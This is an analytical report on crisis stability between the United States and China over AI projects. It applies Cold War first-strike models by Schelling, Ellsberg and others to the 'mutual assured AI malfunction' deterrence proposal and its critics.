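# Crisis stability and first-mover incentives under AI deterrence

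## The deterrence proposal and the meaning of crisis stability

In nuclear strategy, two rivals have crisis stability when neither would gain by attacking first, even in a crisis. Strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s for bombers and missiles, and since 2025 writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to the competition between states to build the most capable systems.

The debate concerns two nuclear-armed states, each with a leading AI project on its soil. Each can damage the other's project by hacking its computers, cutting its electricity or, at the extreme, bombing its building. Each government fears being at the other's mercy once the other's project is finished. Some strategists expect this shared vulnerability to restrain both sides. But a government in this position might instead attack while it still can, or rush to finish its own project before anyone stops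 it.

### The 2025 proposal

The best-known version of the hopeful view is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that great powers would not let a rival alone reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They describe a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first attack.

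The rivals threaten the project itself, with means ranging from covert cyberattack to physical attack on datacentres, which house the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI. The word "strike" covers that whole range. In the podcast transcript *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks called bombing extremely escalatory and largely needless, since an attacker could disable the power plant next to the datacentre instead.

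The trigger is a bid for dominance, and the clearest example would be an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research by people using AI as an aid. As a rough illustration, Hendrycks said on the podcast that a company with some 200 researchers might suddenly have 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. A modest lead (the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability) could then become permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a trigger. The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and they think it is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid.

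A government watching a rival's recursion would fear that the rival might gain a decisive advantage if it kept control of the result, meaning a lead in power large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Hendrycks's examples are an effective missile defence and sensors that find submarines at sea, either of which could take away other states' ability to answer a nuclear attack. The government would also fear the rival losing control, which would endanger every country, including the rival's own allies.

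The three also claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is comparatively easy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading datacentres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Repairing these weaknesses would take time and slow the builder down. They therefore see offence dominance, meaning that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending.

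The word "already" needs qualification, because Hendrycks said on the podcast that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think the idea had China's attention yet. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for general readers in TIME, claims that MAIM will become the default regime as nations recognize the possibility. The statements are compatible if "already" refers to means and motives, and the future tense refers to governments' awareness of them. But a threat cannot deter a government that has not noticed it, even though it may still end in sabotage.

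MAIM also differs from MAD in that it relies on striking first, whereas MAD deters attacks by threatening retaliation. As Hendrycks and Khoja explain, a rival disrupts a project when it sees an imminent threat, and the scheme requires neither retaliation nor knowledge of who did the damage. MAIM therefore depends on a project reaching some point at which attacking it is the better choice. The regime can be stable only while both sides are short of that point and each can tell that the other is too. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They write that rational states will escalate without cooperative measures, and they offer MAIM's safeguards, such as agreed escalation ladders and datacentre inspections, as the remedy. Critics doubt several steps of the argument, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the dispute into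 three claims and the grounds for doubting each.

### The parties in late 2026

The two states are the United States and China. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, treats them as the leaders in AI and describes a poor nuclear climate. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and managing three nuclear "peers" is harder than managing two. Russia is also relevant because, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, a nuclear power with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

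Private firms develop most AI, and they do not always want what their governments want. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, had called for slower development (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a conspiracy that pleased only China, and the Speaker of the House said that hurried regulation would lose the race. Xi Jinping had warned in June of a loss of control over the technology, but his government also rejected calls to slow down. According to a Carnegie researcher, it regards such calls as an American effort to assert dominance. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is nonetheless the rational choice for each state.

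This split between builders and governments complicates deterrence. A company may speed up for commercial reasons while its government has decided nothing, and a foreign intelligence service would have trouble telling that apart from a national bid for dominance.

As of September 2026 no government appears to have adopted MAIM as doctrine, but that is little evidence about whether any are preparing for it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence and cyber services are ordinarily tasked with spying on a rival's technology and preparing attacks against it, whatever their governments declare in public.

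### Stability, preemption and prevention

Fink (2019) notes that American and Soviet experts generally understood crisis stability as "first strike stability" and treated it, alongside arms-race stability, as one component of a stable nuclear relationship. Submarines illustrate both. If two states each keep enough missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, neither gains by attacking first, because the victim can still retaliate devastatingly. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. The submarines also favour arms-race stability, in which neither side gains by speeding up its own build-up, because extra missiles would not help either side find the other's submarines.

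Both conditions also failed at times during the Cold War. According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on preempting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. This helped prompt his decision to send missiles to Cuba, and worry about the survival of his forces also contributed to a large build-up of long-range weapons.

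Acton regards the two instabilities as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears attack can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. AI may bring these timescales closer together. Datacentres take years to build, and takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might also last years (a slow takeoff). But it might last only weeks or months (a fast takeoff), in which case the build-up would itself be the crisis.

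Two further terms separate the reasons for attacking first. Preemption means attacking because the other side seems about to attack; the usual example is Israel's assault on Egypt in June 1967. Prevention means attacking because the other side will grow too strong later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM a form of preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. On the standard definitions both are closer to prevention, and the 2025 paper itself speaks of "preventive sabotage". (The comparison is a mixed recommendation. Perry World House judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and coerce it into giving up the programme had not succeeded by late 2026.)

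If a rival visibly stands its forces down, that may reassure a government tempted to preempt, but it will not reassure one tempted by prevention. The second government fears the rival's project, which continues even while the missiles stay in their silos, and it is focused on the limited period in which a strike can still work.

Acton would reserve the term "crisis stability" for cases in which a state uses nuclear weapons because it fears its opponent is about to do so. This definition is clean, but it would exclude a strike on a datacentre meant to stop a rival's superintelligence, which is the case MAIM is about. The wider definition, under which a crisis is stable if neither side would gain by attacking first, whatever its motive, fits AI better.

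### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the classic account of preemption between parties who both want peace, the American economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear alone could push them into war. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder means to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar means to shoot, and so on. If surprise gives an advantage, each of these suspicions is a reason to fire first, and each man's reason strengthens the other's. A temptation too small to cause an attack by itself might grow in this way until it leads to one that neither side wanted.

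Schelling then tried to model this and got a less obvious result, that the fears do not compound at all if the risk of a mistaken or irrational attack is low enough. In the version reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives each side 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a chance, known to both, of attacking through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 per cent for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance that the other side will attack in this way exceeds 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack, so the threshold here is 50 per cent.

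The spiral returns when Schelling assumes that each side has an imperfect warning system. A side that grows more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it responds. That makes a false alarm more likely, which gives the other side good reason to demand less evidence too. An AI rivalry looks vulnerable to this version of the problem because warning would depend on espionage and guesses about what a datacentre is doing. Engineers may also be slow to establish whether a training run failed because of a software fault or sabotage.

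### Four temptations

Talk of an "AI race" tends to run together several things that a frightened government might do.

A government might strike a rival's AI project, mostly to prevent the rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It would do so because it expects the project to yield that advantage and believes sabotage can still delay it. The temptation to strike depends on the strike's drawbacks, how well it would work, and the danger of waiting. A single inequality can relate these three factors.

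A state might strike the forces that threaten its own AI project, such as the servers from which hackers operate or the missiles within range of its datacentres. Its motive would be fear of an imminent attack, as in Schelling's burglar example. This kind of strike is also the one that could most easily turn an AI dispute nuclear. Acton observes that precise conventional weapons can now threaten nuclear forces, so a government that saw its missile bases under attack might not believe that the attacker only wanted to protect datacentres.

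A state might sprint, which means speeding up or hiding its project to finish before rivals can respond. For example, a government might move its best researchers to an undisclosed site and double their supply of chips. A rival that finds out has a new reason to strike, even though nobody has attacked yet.

A government that fears sabotage might also deploy a system before it is ready. If it learned that sabotage could be days away, it could put a powerful but not fully tested model in charge of the country's cyber defences, or let it direct research on its successor, reasoning that an untested system is worth more than a wrecked one. Strategists call this use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the urge to use an asset early because it may soon be gone. Unlike a sprint, which shortens the development work, early deployment puts an unfinished system into use, and its makers may not be able to control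 it.

A measure that weakens one of these temptations may strengthen another. A credible threat of sabotage can discourage a government from expanding its project openly, but it also makes secrecy more valuable and gives the government a reason to attack the saboteurs before they act. Burying a datacentre under rock would make a strike nearly pointless once the work was done, so a rival that saw the excavation might strike during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that others could read as a drastic escalation.

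Nuclear planners met the same difficulty in arms control. In a RAND study, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that cutting the American and Soviet arsenals would do little for stability by itself and might make a first strike more tempting, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the totals. They wanted any cuts to come with better basing. A cap on AI computing could have a similar effect. If it left each country with one very large datacentre, both would have less capacity for a sprint, but each could end the other's programme by destroying a single target.

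## How to calculate the temptation to strike first

The Cold War calculation uses two losses and a probability. Let *a* be what a state loses by striking first and *b* what it loses if the enemy strikes first, each measured against continued peace. If the state puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, it loses *pb* on average by waiting and *a* by striking. Striking is the better choice when *pb* is greater than *a*, that is, when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

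If both sides keep their missiles on submarines, a surprise attack would leave most of the enemy's force intact, so the attacker would suffer almost as much as the victim. With *a* = 95 and *b* = 100, a government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an enemy attack before striking made sense. If the missiles instead stand unprotected at a few known sites, a surprise attack could destroy most of them and leave the enemy little to retaliate with. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 10 per cent, and one ambiguous radar report might be enough to cross it. The thresholds differ because going first reduces a government's loss by only 5 in the first case but by 90 in the second.

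### Ellsberg's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the research organisation RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He wanted a way to test proposals for new weapons. He assigned a value to each of three outcomes for each superpower: no all-out war, a war it starts, and a war the enemy starts. *a* is the difference in value between peace and starting the war, and *b* is the difference between peace and suffering the first strike.

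Ellsberg's example was a proposal to base intermediate-range missiles in Europe so that the Soviet Union would suffer more if it attacked. But the missiles were unprotected, immobile and slow to launch, so a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy them and Soviet losses would barely rise. If the United States fired them first, Soviet losses would be far higher. To use invented numbers, the Soviet loss from striking first (*a*) might rise from 60 to 61 and the loss from being struck first (*b*) from 80 to 120. The Soviet critical risk, the threshold for striking first, would then fall from 75 per cent to 51. The missiles would also make an American first strike more rewarding, and Soviet planners who saw this might think one more likely. Missiles meant to deter a Soviet attack could therefore make one more tempting. Ellsberg preferred submarines and other forces that are hard to destroy but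 add little to a first strike.

Ellsberg also looked at the margin by which waiting is better than striking, *a* − *pb*. If a government puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent, it will wait whether the missiles are on submarines or exposed, but the margin is 90 with submarines and only 5 with exposed missiles. A small miscalculation could eliminate a margin of 5. He thought a wide margin would also lead governments to take more care over accidents, false alarms and unauthorised launches.

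### How one side's fear raises the other's

So far *p* has been fixed, but the enemy is making the same calculation, and its answer depends partly on what it fears. Schelling found that the two sides' fears compound only if fear itself makes an attack more likely, as it does with an imperfect warning system. He also suggested a version for cabinets, in which ministers disagree about how much danger justifies an attack. More of them therefore favour one as the danger grows, and accidents such as who is absent that day can decide whether supporters of an attack have a majority.

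Suppose, as a simplified example, that each side has a 4 per cent chance of attacking by mistake even when calm, and that each percentage point of danger it sees from the other side adds half a point to that chance. Responding to the other's 4 per cent raises each side's chance to 6 per cent. Responding to that 6 per cent raises it to 7, and further rounds bring it to 7.5 and eventually to 8, where it settles. If each point of danger added three-quarters of a point, the chance would settle at 16 per cent, and if it added a full point, the chance would never settle. Schelling's general condition for a stable outcome is that the product of the two sides' rates of response is less than one.

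Governments with exposed missiles and a critical risk of 10 per cent would hold back at a perceived risk of 8 per cent and attack at 16. With submarines and a critical risk of 95 per cent, they would hold back at either level, so Ellsberg thought the feedback mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low. The feedback can also work in reverse, because an enemy on higher alert is harder to surprise. Schelling shows that this can offset and sometimes outweigh the extra fear.

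The *a*/*b* rule exaggerates the temptation in one respect, because it assumes that a state that decides to strike always does so before the enemy. In Schelling's game the two attacks may coincide, so he compares the odds of an enemy attack with the loss from attacking needlessly divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. In his example both losses are 0.5, so the ratio is 1 and the threshold is a 50 per cent chance of enemy attack. Under the *a*/*b* rule it would be 33 per cent.

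### From thresholds to indices

In the 1980s, analysts turned this kind of comparison into indices for judging whole arsenals. O'Neill (1987), in *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*, defined crisis instability as the danger of war caused by each side's fear that the other is about to attack. He set out criteria that any measure of it should meet and justified his own index with axioms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

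O'Neill then applied the index to a simple model of nuclear war. He found that missile defences tend to harm stability unless they are very large and the side that strikes first gains no advantage in attacking the other's defences. The *a*/*b* rule suggests why. A modest defence cannot stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles the enemy has left after being struck first. So it reduces the loss from striking first much more than the loss from being struck first. If it cut *a* from 95 to 60 and *b* from 100 to 98, the threshold would fall from 95 per cent to 61 per cent.

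Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, worked on the same problem. His 1988 study with colleagues compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and risking an enemy strike. A year later, Kent and David Thaler developed a fuller method in *First-Strike Stability*, which defines such stability as a situation where neither superpower sees the other as having a motive to strike first. To make such a comparison, an analyst works through a war started by each side in turn, estimates which weapons would survive and what damage they would do, and converts the damage into costs. In their 1990 sequel, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler judged first-strike stability to be robust at the time but concluded, like O'Neill, that nationwide missile defences would generally weaken it.

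These methods treat an advantage in going first as the source of the danger. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, showed that four general conditions guarantee that no player strikes first in equilibrium, even when striking first brings an advantage. In equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing only its own choices. Powell concluded that a first-strike advantage is only one of several interacting factors in crisis stability.

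A first-strike advantage can go unused. In a game of Schelling's, two players with the same payoffs take turns, and each may attack or pass. Peace is worth more than a successful surprise, so the player with the last turn will pass. The player before knows this and passes too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. A risk of mistaken attack changes the result only if it is large enough over the whole crisis. If that risk is 5 per cent at each turn, the chance that the opponent attacks at some point exceeds 50 per cent if the opponent has at least 14 turns left. A player who expected the crisis to last that long would attack immediately. A crisis that is safe for a day may therefore be unsafe with the same weapons if both sides expect it to last for months.

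### Politics and the value of peace

The main criticism of the indices is that they measure weapons and leave out politics, especially how much each government values the status quo. In Ellsberg's model, if a government values peace at 100, striking first at 5 and suffering the first strike at 0, then *a* is 95, *b* is 100 and the critical risk is 95 per cent. If that government loses its allies, faces an uprising and comes to value peace at only 10, its critical risk falls to 50 per cent (5 divided by 10), even though neither side's weapons have changed. If it valued peace at less than 5, it would attack even with no fear of being attacked. An index that compared only the damage from striking first and from being struck first would stay the same throughout.

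*Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990* (Glasser) used a model of nuclear exchange to project that crisis instability would rise over those five years. This does not strictly contradict Kent and Thaler's 1990 verdict, since instability can rise and still be low. But over the same period the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, and the Cold War largely ended. Whatever had happened to the military incentives, the political reasons for using the weapons had weakened, and a calculation based on warheads could not capture that change. One possible remedy is to model the leaders as well as the forces, an approach named in the title of Davis's *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989).

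A poor score on an index of first-strike incentives might even accompany fewer wars. Using a formal model, Trager (2024) found in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because states that know a border clash could turn nuclear have more reason to avoid it. This does not make exposed missiles desirable, since any war that did begin would be far more dangerous. The index covers that danger but not the lower chance of conventional war.

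### A strike condition for AI

For AI, the calculation must include a second danger. A government deciding whether to sabotage a foreign datacentre may have little fear of an attack that week and mainly fear that the rival's project will succeed. Let *q* be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage and *w* the loss if it does. The expected loss from waiting is then *pb* + *qw*.

A strike would remove only part of this loss, because the rival may have a second site or may rebuild. Let *e* be the share that a strike averts. The cost *a* now means the cost of the strike itself: retaliation, the risk of a wider war, diplomatic damage and the loss of hacking tools that work only once. A state that strikes pays *a* and still bears the share of the danger that the strike failed to remove. Striking therefore beats waiting when

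*e*(*pb* + *qw*) > *a*

This strike condition was devised for this report and is not a published or tested model, and the numbers that follow are invented. The condition reduces to the Cold War rule if the rival has no prospect of a decisive advantage (*q* = 0) and a strike removes the whole danger (*e* = 1).

Take *a* = 40, *b* = 60, *w* = 100, *p* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.8. If the government thinks the rival has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage (*q* = 0.2), waiting carries an expected loss of 6 from attack (*pb*) and 20 from the rival's success (*qw*). A strike would avert 80 per cent of that total, or 20.8. This is less than the loss of 40 from striking (*a*), so the government waits. If *q* rises to 0.6, the expected loss from waiting rises to 66, a strike averts 52.8 and the government strikes. Striking becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds 0.44.

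In this example, fear of attack adds very little to the temptation to strike. If the rival could prove that it would never attack, *p* would fall to zero, but the tipping point for *q* would rise only from 44 per cent to 50, so a government that put *q* at 0.6 would still strike. A government that had no fear of the rival's project would strike only if it thought an attack more than 83 per cent likely. Measures designed to calm a nuclear crisis, such as standing forces down, act mainly on *p*, so they would do little here, where most of the temptation comes from *qw*.

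One state's fear of its rival's AI project can still make the rival fear an attack. Suppose the follower in the race puts *q* at 0.6 and is ready to strike, while the leader puts it at 0.2 because it expects to finish first. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader would rather wait. But if it learns what the follower is planning, its estimate of *p* will rise, and once that passes 50 per cent, the leader does better to strike the follower's forces before they act. The follower's motive would be preventive and the leader's preemptive, but neither would attack if the follower were less worried about the leader's project.

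Changes in technology and policy affect different terms, and some of them affect several:

| Term | What pushes towards a strike | What pushes towards waiting |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, cost of striking | Covert methods that the victim cannot trace | Likely retaliation, or a risk of nuclear escalation |
| *p*, chance that the rival strikes | False alarms; signs that the rival fears an attack | Reliable warning; communication in a crisis |
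| *b*, loss if the rival strikes | Dependence on a single exposed project | Backups and spare capacity |
| *q*, chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage | A rival's sprint; secrecy about its progress | Inspections; proof that the project has slowed |
| *w*, loss if it does | A fast takeoff that makes the lead permanent | Short leads; rapid spread of the technology; nuclear forces that the new AI cannot disarm |
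| *e*, share of the losses that a strike averts | A few large datacentres that are hard to replace | Hardened or dispersed sites; copies of the model elsewhere |

Mutual vulnerability can either discourage or encourage a first strike. If each side can wreck the other's project in return, the threat of retaliation raises *a*. But easy sabotage also raises *e* and may raise *p*. In the example with *q* at 0.6, retaliation would have to push *a* above 52.8 for the government to hold back. In the example with *q* at 0.2, the same threat would change nothing, since the government was already waiting. Whether mutual vulnerability makes a first strike less tempting therefore depends on how much retaliation raises *a* compared with how much the same vulnerability raises the value of striking.

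Some changes also affect when a government chooses to act. If a rival is about to bury its datacentre, *e* is high today and will be low next year, so a government may strike now even if the present danger alone would not lead it to. A sprint raises the other side's *q*, yet the sprinting government may still expect to gain from it, a puzzle that race models address. A government might also deliberately raise the risk of nuclear war to make its rival stop, a tactic called brinkmanship. This increases the harm the rival expects from continuing its project, which the condition does not include.

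The condition also uses a single value of *e* for both losses, though a real strike might avert them unequally. Sabotaging a training run could set back the rival's project but leave its hackers and missiles untouched, which would reduce *qw* but not *pb*. With *q* at 0.6, the averted loss would fall from 52.8 to 48, which is still enough to justify the strike. The difference would matter more to the leader in the earlier example, whose main reason to attack is the follower's forces.

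Hendrycks and his co-authors raise a further danger, that the rival might lose control of its system. This danger would need its own term, because a project can run out of control without giving its owner any advantage. Adding that term would make a strike look better at every value of *q*. The same danger would also give a government some reason to fear its own project, and a strike abroad would not reduce that risk.

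Attitudes to risk also complicate the calculation. The condition treats a 60 per cent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 60, but a government facing the end of its independence might accept a certain loss far greater than 60 to avoid that risk. Ellsberg avoided the problem by using a scale of value that already reflects how the decision-maker ranks gambles. The arithmetic holds if *w* is measured that way, but if *w* stands for money or lives, the arithmetic may understate the temptation for a government that dreads the worst outcome. The same dread could also deter a government from striking, since a strike that escalated to nuclear war might be the worst outcome.

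Even when striking is better than waiting without a deal, a negotiated limit on both projects might be better than either. Ellsberg allowed "wait" to stand for the best available alternative to striking, which might be such a limit. Researchers use bargaining models of prevention to study why two governments sometimes fail to reach a deal that both would prefer.

Finally, the condition describes a single decision, but rivals face that decision repeatedly. A government that waits can still strike next month, perhaps with better intelligence, so a narrow result in favour of striking now is a weak reason to strike. A strike may also only delay the rival, and once the rival rebuilds, the old estimate of *p* will be too low, because having been attacked gives the rival a reason to strike first.

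## Whether mutual vulnerability stabilises AI rivalry

Mutual vulnerability stabilised the Cold War because each side could destroy the other's cities but not the submarines that would retaliate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which kept both populations exposed.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depended on the submarines. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's retaliatory force, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and *I* the cost of launching. Striking pays only if victory is worth more than

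*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With invented values of 5 for *I* and 100 for *D*, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy would strike for a prize worth about 17. With a 10 per cent chance, the prize would have to be worth 950. Exposed cities make *D* large, but this deters an attacker only if the enemy's forces are likely to survive.

### What MAIM leaves exposed

Under MAIM, the exposed asset is the AI project, which a state expects to be a source of its future power. A successful strike benefits the attacker by delaying or removing a threat. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, that this inverts the logic of MAD.

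AI deterrence also requires governments to act earlier. A president who receives an ambiguous warning of nuclear attack can wait for certainty, because the country's submarines would survive the attack. A government that waits until a rival has finished a superintelligence may have lost its chance to respond, so it must act on a forecast of what the rival's project will become.

The struck state keeps its nuclear forces, which can make a strike more dangerous for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. But few would believe a threat of nuclear war over one corrupted training run, since carrying it out would invite the destruction of the threatening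 state's own cities. Nuclear forces therefore add much more risk to bombing a datacentre than to quietly hacking one.

Secure arsenals would also make waiting less dangerous. Delaney argues in a later review for IAPS that states can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable every missile might leave dozens of warheads usable. A state confident of this would have less to fear from a rival's superintelligence. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make governments quick to strike in a crisis.

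### Offence-defence theory

Political scientists have a general theory of when vulnerability leads to war. Robert Jervis set out its best-known version in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis thought its severity depended on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining the two gives four worlds, to which the last column adds an AI counterpart:

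| World | Jervis's judgement | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Attack easier, preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous; even peaceful states may strike first | Exposed datacentres doing secret work |
| Defence easier, preparations look alike | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure | Protected datacentres doing secret work |
| Attack easier, preparations look different | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggression may still pay | Exposed datacentres open to inspection |
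| Defence easier, preparations look different | Doubly stable | Protected datacentres open to inspection |

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about how vulnerable AI projects are to attack, the present rivalry most resembles the doubly dangerous world. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Supporters of MAIM would open the projects to inspection but leave them vulnerable. Mazarr would make them harder to attack, as would Frelinger and Mueller in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

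Jervis's account of nuclear weapons explains why vulnerability could be stabilising in some cases and dangerous in others. Because he regarded deterrence as a substitute for defence, he considered submarine missiles defensive if they could hit cities but could not destroy the enemy's missiles. They protected their owner without threatening the enemy's ability to retaliate. By the same standard, a cyberweapon that can wreck a rival's AI project is offensive, even if its owner built it only out of fear.

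Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later refined the theory by proposing to measure the offense-defense balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to take territory to what the defender spends to hold it. Applied to AI, this ratio would compare the cost of sabotage with the cost of protection, but it would omit the retaliation a saboteur might suffer, which can make even a cheap attack a serious mistake. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that writers also use "offense-defense balance" to mean how much damage an attack does or how difficult it is.

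Stephen Van Evera argued that war becomes likelier when governments think conquest is easy, and that they have often been wrong to think so. A government that overestimated its hackers might therefore attack a rival's AI project that it could barely slow down.

### Whether a middle range is stable

The theory appears to leave MAIM with a dilemma. If rivals can easily disable a project, a bid for dominance will probably fail, but striking first becomes more attractive. If they cannot, they have little reason to strike but also no way to stop a bid. MAIM needs conditions under which a government strikes a rival's bid for dominance but not its ordinary research.

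The strike condition from the previous section, *e*(*pb* + *qw*) > *a*, shows when this can happen. In the earlier example, waiting carried an expected loss of 26 when the rival had a 20 per cent chance of a decisive advantage and 66 when it had a 60 per cent chance. Suppose that ordinary research gives the rival the lower chance and a bid the higher. For three illustrative costs of striking, the government strikes only a bid if *e*, the share of the loss that a strike averts, falls within these limits:

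| Cost of striking (*a*) | Share averted (*e*) |
|---|---|
| 5, as for a hack that nobody can trace | 8 to 19 per cent |
| 20, as for sabotage that the victim can trace | 30 to 77 per cent |
| 40, as for an open attack | 61 to 100 per cent |

The government strikes neither project below each range and both above it. Cheap, untraceable sabotage makes this middle range very narrow, while fear of retaliation widens it by protecting ordinary research. If the cost of a strike rose above 66, however, no strike would be worthwhile and the threat would not be credible.

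The range can also disappear in a crisis. Suppose the government loses 20 by striking but averts 70 per cent of the loss it would otherwise suffer. It leaves ordinary research alone while it sees a 10 per cent chance of being attacked, but strikes once that chance passes about 14 per cent. If it loses 40 by striking, the chance has to pass 62 per cent. Ellsberg wanted nuclear planners to examine this safety margin, the gap between the chance of attack a government sees and the chance at which it would strike.

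Stability depends on the government being able to recognise a rival's bid for decisive advantage. If it sees a 40 per cent chance of such an advantage whether or not the rival is making a bid, it will strike in both cases or in neither, so the rival gains nothing by holding back. Jason Ross Arnold identifies this weakness in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

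### Whether the danger comes from MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from superintelligence itself. Even without MAIM, a state close to sole control of it would frighten its rivals, and poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push those rivals towards early or mistaken attacks. In their account, MAIM's safeguards give some order to an existing impulse towards sabotage. Wary states would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop cheating, so Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to cooperation.

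The critics' best-known warning came from RAND in March 2025. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that each side would watch the other's projects with near-paranoia because neither could tell when the critical moment had arrived. Mazarr recalls them writing that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is backwards because they see the bid for total dominance as coercive and sabotage as self-defence.

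Hendrycks and Khoja are right that neither the fear of a decisive advantage nor the ability to sabotage depends on any doctrine. But a government can increase that fear by announcing that it is ready to attack. Their advice against drastically hardening AI projects would also keep those projects easy to disable. That is a policy choice, and they need to show that it is safer than protecting the projects.

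### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. The red line was clear, the victim could see an attack coming and knew who had launched it, and the victim's retaliatory force would survive and reach its targets. The weapons stayed under control, and both sides understood the situation. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these features (the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are uncertain.

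Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of a retaliatory system, and that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. Their reply is convincing for the builder, who can fear sabotage without knowing who would do it, but less convincing for the saboteur. A government that doesn't expect to be identified has less reason to hold back, which is why the untraceable hack has the narrowest range in the table. A preemptive system also needs a recognisable danger sign even more than a retaliatory one does, because it has to act before the harm occurs.

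Wildeford and Delaney fear that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the red line and say that most projections give rivals months or years to respond after a state crosses it. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit.

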